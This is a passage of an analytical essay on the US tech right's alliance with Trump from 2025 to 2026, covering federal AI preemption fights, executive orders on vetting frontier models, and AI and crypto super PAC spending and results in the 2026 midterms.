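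In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas linked the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, a concern of Nashville's musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the provision once his deal had failed. Still, the tech right and its allies had not found the votes to keep it.

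After another attempt in the annual defense bill also failed, Trump issued an order on December 11 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a bill for federal preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. The bill was to leave child safety laws in place.

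The order was a weak victory for Sacks because a president can't cancel a state law. The administration still needed a court or Congress to do that. Platformer reports that in spring 2026, officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own AI bills, which suggests the order hadn't settled the matter.

### Musk's break with Trump

Musk spent the first months of the administration running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that cut federal staff and contracts. Social conservatives who wanted a smaller bureaucracy saw it as the coalition's most promising joint project. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and within days called the budget bill a "disgusting abomination" because of the debt it would add.

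On June 5 Musk and Trump fell out in public. Musk wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Bannon urged Trump to seize SpaceX and investigate Musk's immigration status. Vance stood by the president, and Sacks kept his job. In July Musk announced a new "America Party," but he soon dropped the idea. By November he was back at the White House for a dinner.

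Musk's quarrel fits the story of technologists against populists less well than the other two do. His main complaint was about the national debt, and no other leading member of the tech right followed him out. Bannon got Musk, his enemy, out of the government, but by May 2026 Musk was again phoning Trump about AI policy.

### The order Sacks tried to stop

Sacks gave up his post in late March 2026. The policy he had defended came under pressure soon afterwards, mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Officials who had mocked Biden's interest in testing models before release began planning similar tests.

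*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes how administration officials disagreed about how far the order should go. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." CAISI and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. The resulting draft allowed companies to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated support.

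Trump was due to sign it on May 21. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Then he called Trump to warn that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made similar calls. Trump postponed the signing while some of the invited executives were still on their way to Washington.

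Much of the populist right wanted the opposite. That same week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had published a letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute then released a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, but Kahn notes that other polls had also found most Republicans fearful about AI.

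Sacks's victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed an order on June 2 that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the shelved draft. One difference was a shorter period of government access, 30 days instead of 90.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may choose those partners together with officials. The text also rules out reading this as authority for a mandatory license or permit, so on paper Sacks had won on licensing, though he had lost on testing.

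### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

The distinction lasted ten days. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that let users search for security flaws, and its chief executive told the Treasury secretary. On June 12 the government barred foreigners from using either model under export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

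Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He had some reason to suspect this, because in May officials had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos but had given less scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. A vendetta seemed less likely two weeks later, when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the strongest version, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had launched a frontier model that way before. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic had not been a special case.

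OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted its restrictions on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The public had been without Fable for less than three weeks.

Sacks objected on X, writing that Trump had been "exactly right" a year earlier to favor innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Other AI investors were more open to regulation. Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build when the rules kept changing (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

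Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico they considered the administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarized the findings on June 27. One executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime." An adviser who works with the companies said they were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated with more export controls.

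These were mostly anonymous complaints from people who had lost sales, but the record supports the comparison. Biden's officials asked for notices and test results, and their last major rule would have limited exports of chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They never stopped a domestic release. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's Commerce Department, also blamed the earlier deregulation. He argued that officials who had dismissed the risks hired no experts and prepared no procedure, so they had to make one up when a dangerous model appeared. He exaggerated in describing "an almost complete moratorium on new releases," given how soon Fable returned, but his explanation of the disorder is more convincing than a plot against one company.

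Dean Ball, who wrote most of the AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, described the same problem from the other side of politics. When Trump signed the June order, Ball warned that its voluntary tests would work as compulsory licensing. He then found that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. He thought the security concerns were legitimate but the response was probably an overreaction.

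Andreessen, who had feared an "OPEC of AI" under Biden, responded in June with a long satirical post on X that argued against AI regulation and then for it, both in exaggerated terms, Coinlive reports. In one passage he suggested that today's regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. It is hard to tell from the post what he thought of the June controls. Techdirt, which is hostile to him, looked for any public sign that he or Horowitz regretted supporting Trump and found none.

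The investor Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, said in remarks quoted by Techdirt that business people can live with a president who demands favors, as long as they have access to him and can bargain. They resented Biden, he said, because he "didn't return their calls." Calacanis said he was describing other people's attitude, not his own. That attitude would explain why there was no revolt in June. Sacks's call in May shows that such access could get results, though they may have lasted only twelve days.

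### From September to December 2026

In September Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown, although his officials had held back two companies' models three months before. One explanation is that Trump had never objected to controlling AI companies case by case, only to general rules that would also bind him.

The companies stayed close to Trump anyway. About five weeks before the midterms, Altman, Zuckerberg and others went to the White House to sign on to what he called his "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). Polls already showed opposition to AI and data centers in both parties.

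After Democrats won in November, some technology leaders began planning a sharp change of strategy, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Late that month, Conzett (2026), in *Musk, Zuckerberg, Karp*, described industry leaders as moving further and further from Trump. So the tech right entered December with a sympathetic president who had proved unreliable on AI, and many of its richer and more recent allies were looking to leave.

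### Who got the better of the bargain

There is a strong case that social conservatives lost out. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Ehrett (2026) recalls that Katherine Boyle, a partner at a16z, promised in February 2025 that technology would help make America "pro-family again," for example through remote work and cheaper education. A year later, he argues, technology companies were steering the coalition and social conservatives had nothing to show for their support. He cites wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling, reports of influencers seeking visas meant for people of extraordinary ability, a revived interest in eugenics in Silicon Valley, and an AI policy far from what Trump's voters wanted.

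It is clearer from these facts that social conservatives lost than who beat them. Investors in AI had no obvious stake in abortion pills, and many conservatives outside technology tolerate gambling. Ehrett's essay also came out in June, too early to take much account of the administration's switching off frontier models. His best example is AI policy, where until that spring Sacks usually got his way inside the White House against the wishes of most Republican voters.

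Others reached the opposite verdict after the midterms. In November 2026, Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, called the industry's bet on Trump a near-total failure. MIT Technology Review called the alliance a costly miscalculation, according to Newsroom America's summary of its article. The article cited the election result, victory speeches in which Democrats singled out Musk, Big Tech and data centers, and the silence of executives whose staff wanted to know what came next. It also argued that most industries give to both parties because their projects must outlast any one president.

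This judgment is too harsh on the bargain as a whole. Stablecoin issuers have their law, founders have their tax break, and the SEC no longer pursues Coinbase. The judgment is much more accurate on AI. Congress refused the moratorium, Trump's own officials set up something close to the licensing that Andreessen had warned about, and the other gains depend on executive orders that the next president can revoke on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's.

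## Political money on AI and crypto

A phone call could sometimes change Trump's mind, but Congress has 535 members, and almost every senator had voted against the moratorium on state AI laws. Technology investors relied on super PACs to win over lawmakers. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for ending such spending, dates its growth from the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC.

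### How donations become pressure

The crypto industry developed the method that AI investors later copied. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge fund, spent part of it punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave the rest to allies or possible allies in both parties.

Most of those allies were going to win anyway. Money spent on a safe seat hardly affects the result, but the winner knows who helped and who could pay for a challenger next time. Spending to defeat an opponent buys even more influence for the money, because one expensive defeat can frighten politicians in states where the super PAC has spent nothing.

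Political ads funded by AI and crypto groups seldom mention either industry. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on ads in battleground races without mentioning crypto, according to Fortune (2024). AI groups did much the same two years later. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns. The same AI super PAC paid for an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior."

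Leaving crypto and AI out of the ads makes sense if the intended audience is the candidate. Few voters choose a senator for his views on stablecoins, and many of those who think about AI distrust it, so an ad that was open about the industry's aims might lose votes. The candidate knows who paid in any case. But a victory is then poor evidence of public support for the industry, since the voters were deciding on other issues.

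### The 2024 sums, and Sherrod Brown

Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, most of it through America PAC, a super PAC he founded that paid for canvassing in swing states. Fairshake and its two affiliates spent about $130 million on congressional races, with Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and a16z as their largest donors. Fairshake sought goodwill in both parties, and spent about $10 million each on two Democratic candidates for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won.

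The Fairshake network's biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted tighter control of crypto. The network spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and Brown lost by less than four points. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

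Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in the same election, so Brown would have faced a hard race even without the crypto ads. He ran far ahead of his party's presidential candidate, and the margin was small enough that the $40 million could have made the difference, but nobody can show that it did.

Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for the seat Vance had left to become vice president. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million opposing Brown. Brown won, although the industry had never spent so much on a single race.

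The political climate reversed between Brown's two races, so the results alone don't show whether crypto money had stopped working. In 2024 Trump was on the ballot and won Ohio comfortably, while in 2026 Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats across the country. The ads could have moved the same small share of voters both times, enough to defeat Brown in a bad year for Democrats but not in a good one.

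Armstrong's boast now looks wrong, which matters because much of Fairshake's power depends on lawmakers' fear. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers have much less reason to be afraid. Their fear had limits even before the election. In September 2026, when Brown's 2024 defeat was still the industry's favorite warning, the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, which would have set the wider crypto rules that the stablecoin law left out.

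### Leading the Future

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium, AI investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC modeled on Fairshake, with about $100 million in backing. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake and had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, according to Fortune (2025). The other, Zac Moffatt, had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

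The main committee funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third group, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates friendly to data centers in mid-October 2026. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of crypto and AI money, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $25 million together from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The tracker put the network's total receipts at $80.8 million in early December 2026. Koltai counted $125 million from the Brockmans, a16z and its founders, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group had claimed more than $140 million in April. The group's figure covers affiliates, perhaps including the nonprofit,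 and the tracker may be missing later gifts, because committees report what they receive much less often than what they spend on candidates.

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the people who support such policies, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its main demand is federal preemption. The argument for preemption reported in Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) is the same one the industry made during the moratorium fight.

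The network chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

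The network defeated Bores, but it did not discredit his position. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI rules, argued that a backlash against the ads had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Calvin had an interest in seeing the result that way, but he also pointed out, in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Leading the Future had not celebrated it. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

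Bores also had wealthy backers, which Brown's race gave little reason to expect. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Sledge's figures imply that the two networks together spent about $13 million, and a later report puts the total at $15 million. A legislator watching the race would have seen that writing an AI safety law can attract well-funded opponents and even better-funded supporters.

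### Is it tech right money?

Kate Gage's field guide classifies Leading the Future as "Tech Right," with good reason. Two of its main donors are the men who endorsed Trump for the sake of Little Tech, and it promotes the policies they have argued for since. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in 2025, which makes them hard to describe as neutral businesspeople. According to the tracker, the network had spent $37.6 million by early December, with half supporting Republicans, 28 percent supporting Democrats, 22 percent opposing one Democrat, Bores, and nothing opposing any Republican.

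Still, $10.6 million is a lot to spend on Democrats, and some of it helped produce results that were bad for Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, the more right-wing of the two networks, backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, while the Republican arm of the Anthropic-funded network backed Scott Singer.

The name "tech right" suits the donors and their program better than it suits the spending. Leading the Future and Fairshake both behave like industry lobbies that expect to need votes from both parties. Fairshake's network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans in this cycle and $30 million supporting Democrats. Brockman also doesn't fit the Little Tech story, because he is president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world. Andreessen and Horowitz, who speak for start-ups, had accused such companies of shutting out newer competitors,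 but they and Brockman want the same thing on preemption.

### November 2026

Totals for the midterms vary by source. Transformer's tally, described in *About This Tracker*, covers selected committees with known ties to the AI industry and uses figures from federal filings. By November 6 it showed $72.3 million in independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against candidates without their involvement. Gage divides this into $27.9 million from Leading the Future's network and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. White's tracker had $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats at about the same time. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million, published in September, is larger mainly because it counts what AI companies and donors gave, including to nonprofits, and much of that money never went into ads about candidates.

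The side that wanted lighter rules was outspent, by Transformer's count. Leading the Future had also become cautious. Sledge found that the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October, and the observers he interviewed blamed public anger about AI. Another partial explanation is that an outside group gets more for its money in a primary, because fewer people vote and the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat. But primaries had gone badly too. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost, according to Matt Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (2026).

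Gage lists three competitive general elections that the network entered, and its candidates lost all three. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the network spent $5.2 million on the Republican Darline Graham over the whole campaign, including her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana. The third candidate was Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, on whom the network spent about $509,000. Her race may not belong on Gage's list, because White records the money as primary spending, and Buckhout won her primary.

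Apart from Moskowitz's race, the network's wins came in safe seats. It spent about $10 million in the general election and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

The groups that wanted more regulation did better, but their results differed by party. Public First has a Democratic arm and a Republican one because it wants both parties to take up the issue. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress from San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, and Sledge reports that the company barred the money from being used for elections. By the start of November, the nonprofit had passed about $24 million to super PACs. That may not have broken the restriction, because a restricted gift frees other money for campaigns, but the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose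 whose money went where. The *Networks* page of White's Citation Needed notes a suspicion that Sacks would recognize, that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business.

Two newer groups campaigned against politicians they considered too close to the industry. Gold (2026) reports in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, spent $2.5 million on ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI company employees and teachers' unions. Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts for the two groups, since all their targets lost. But that total counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him, and nine of the ten politicians were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly every close race. She warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate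 from the broader swing against Republicans, and the same caution applies to Leading the Future's defeats.

### A group on the wrong list

Gage also counts the defeats of Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa as losses for the tech right. All three were Republican Senate candidates backed by the Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage calls pro-AI. White, too, counts the group's spending as AI industry money.

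Alliance for Better Future attacks technology companies for seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and asks for protection for children and workers in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). Littlejohn, who chairs its policy council, writes in *Fighting for a Better Future* that the group grew out of a private chat group that conservatives set up to fight the moratorium on state AI laws. He gives its position as "no preemption without protection." Its lobbying filings list children's online safety, privacy and copyright, according to Congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future*.

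The confusion is understandable, because the group's chief executive has also criticized "doomerism" and praised Trump's instincts on AI. In Kansas, the group paid for an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. A voter who saw only that ad would have taken it for the work of Andreessen's network. But the alliance opposes Leading the Future on preemption, Leading the Future's top priority. It belongs with the populist right, and its defeats count as defeats for that side.

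### Data centers, and the super PACs' defense

Local ballot measures showed opposition to the industry most clearly. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centers, the large computer facilities that AI runs on, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to win, so these results overstate national opposition, but a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center also found that 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own area. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races as they took control of Congress.

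Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted wins in all 74 races where the network's candidate was the favorite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races, primaries included. The network lost three of the four competitive general elections. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

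In a statement that Gage quotes, Leading the Future promised to keep going for several elections and added that "2028 will show who actually cares." That was a convenient thing to say after its election losses, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the donors were mainly paying for votes in Congress after the election, which neither Fairshake's 92 percent nor the list of lost races measures. Leading the Future will find out whether it got those votes when preemption next comes up, in a Congress that Democrats control. The $10.6 million it spent on Democrats may then prove more useful than anything it spent on Darline Graham.
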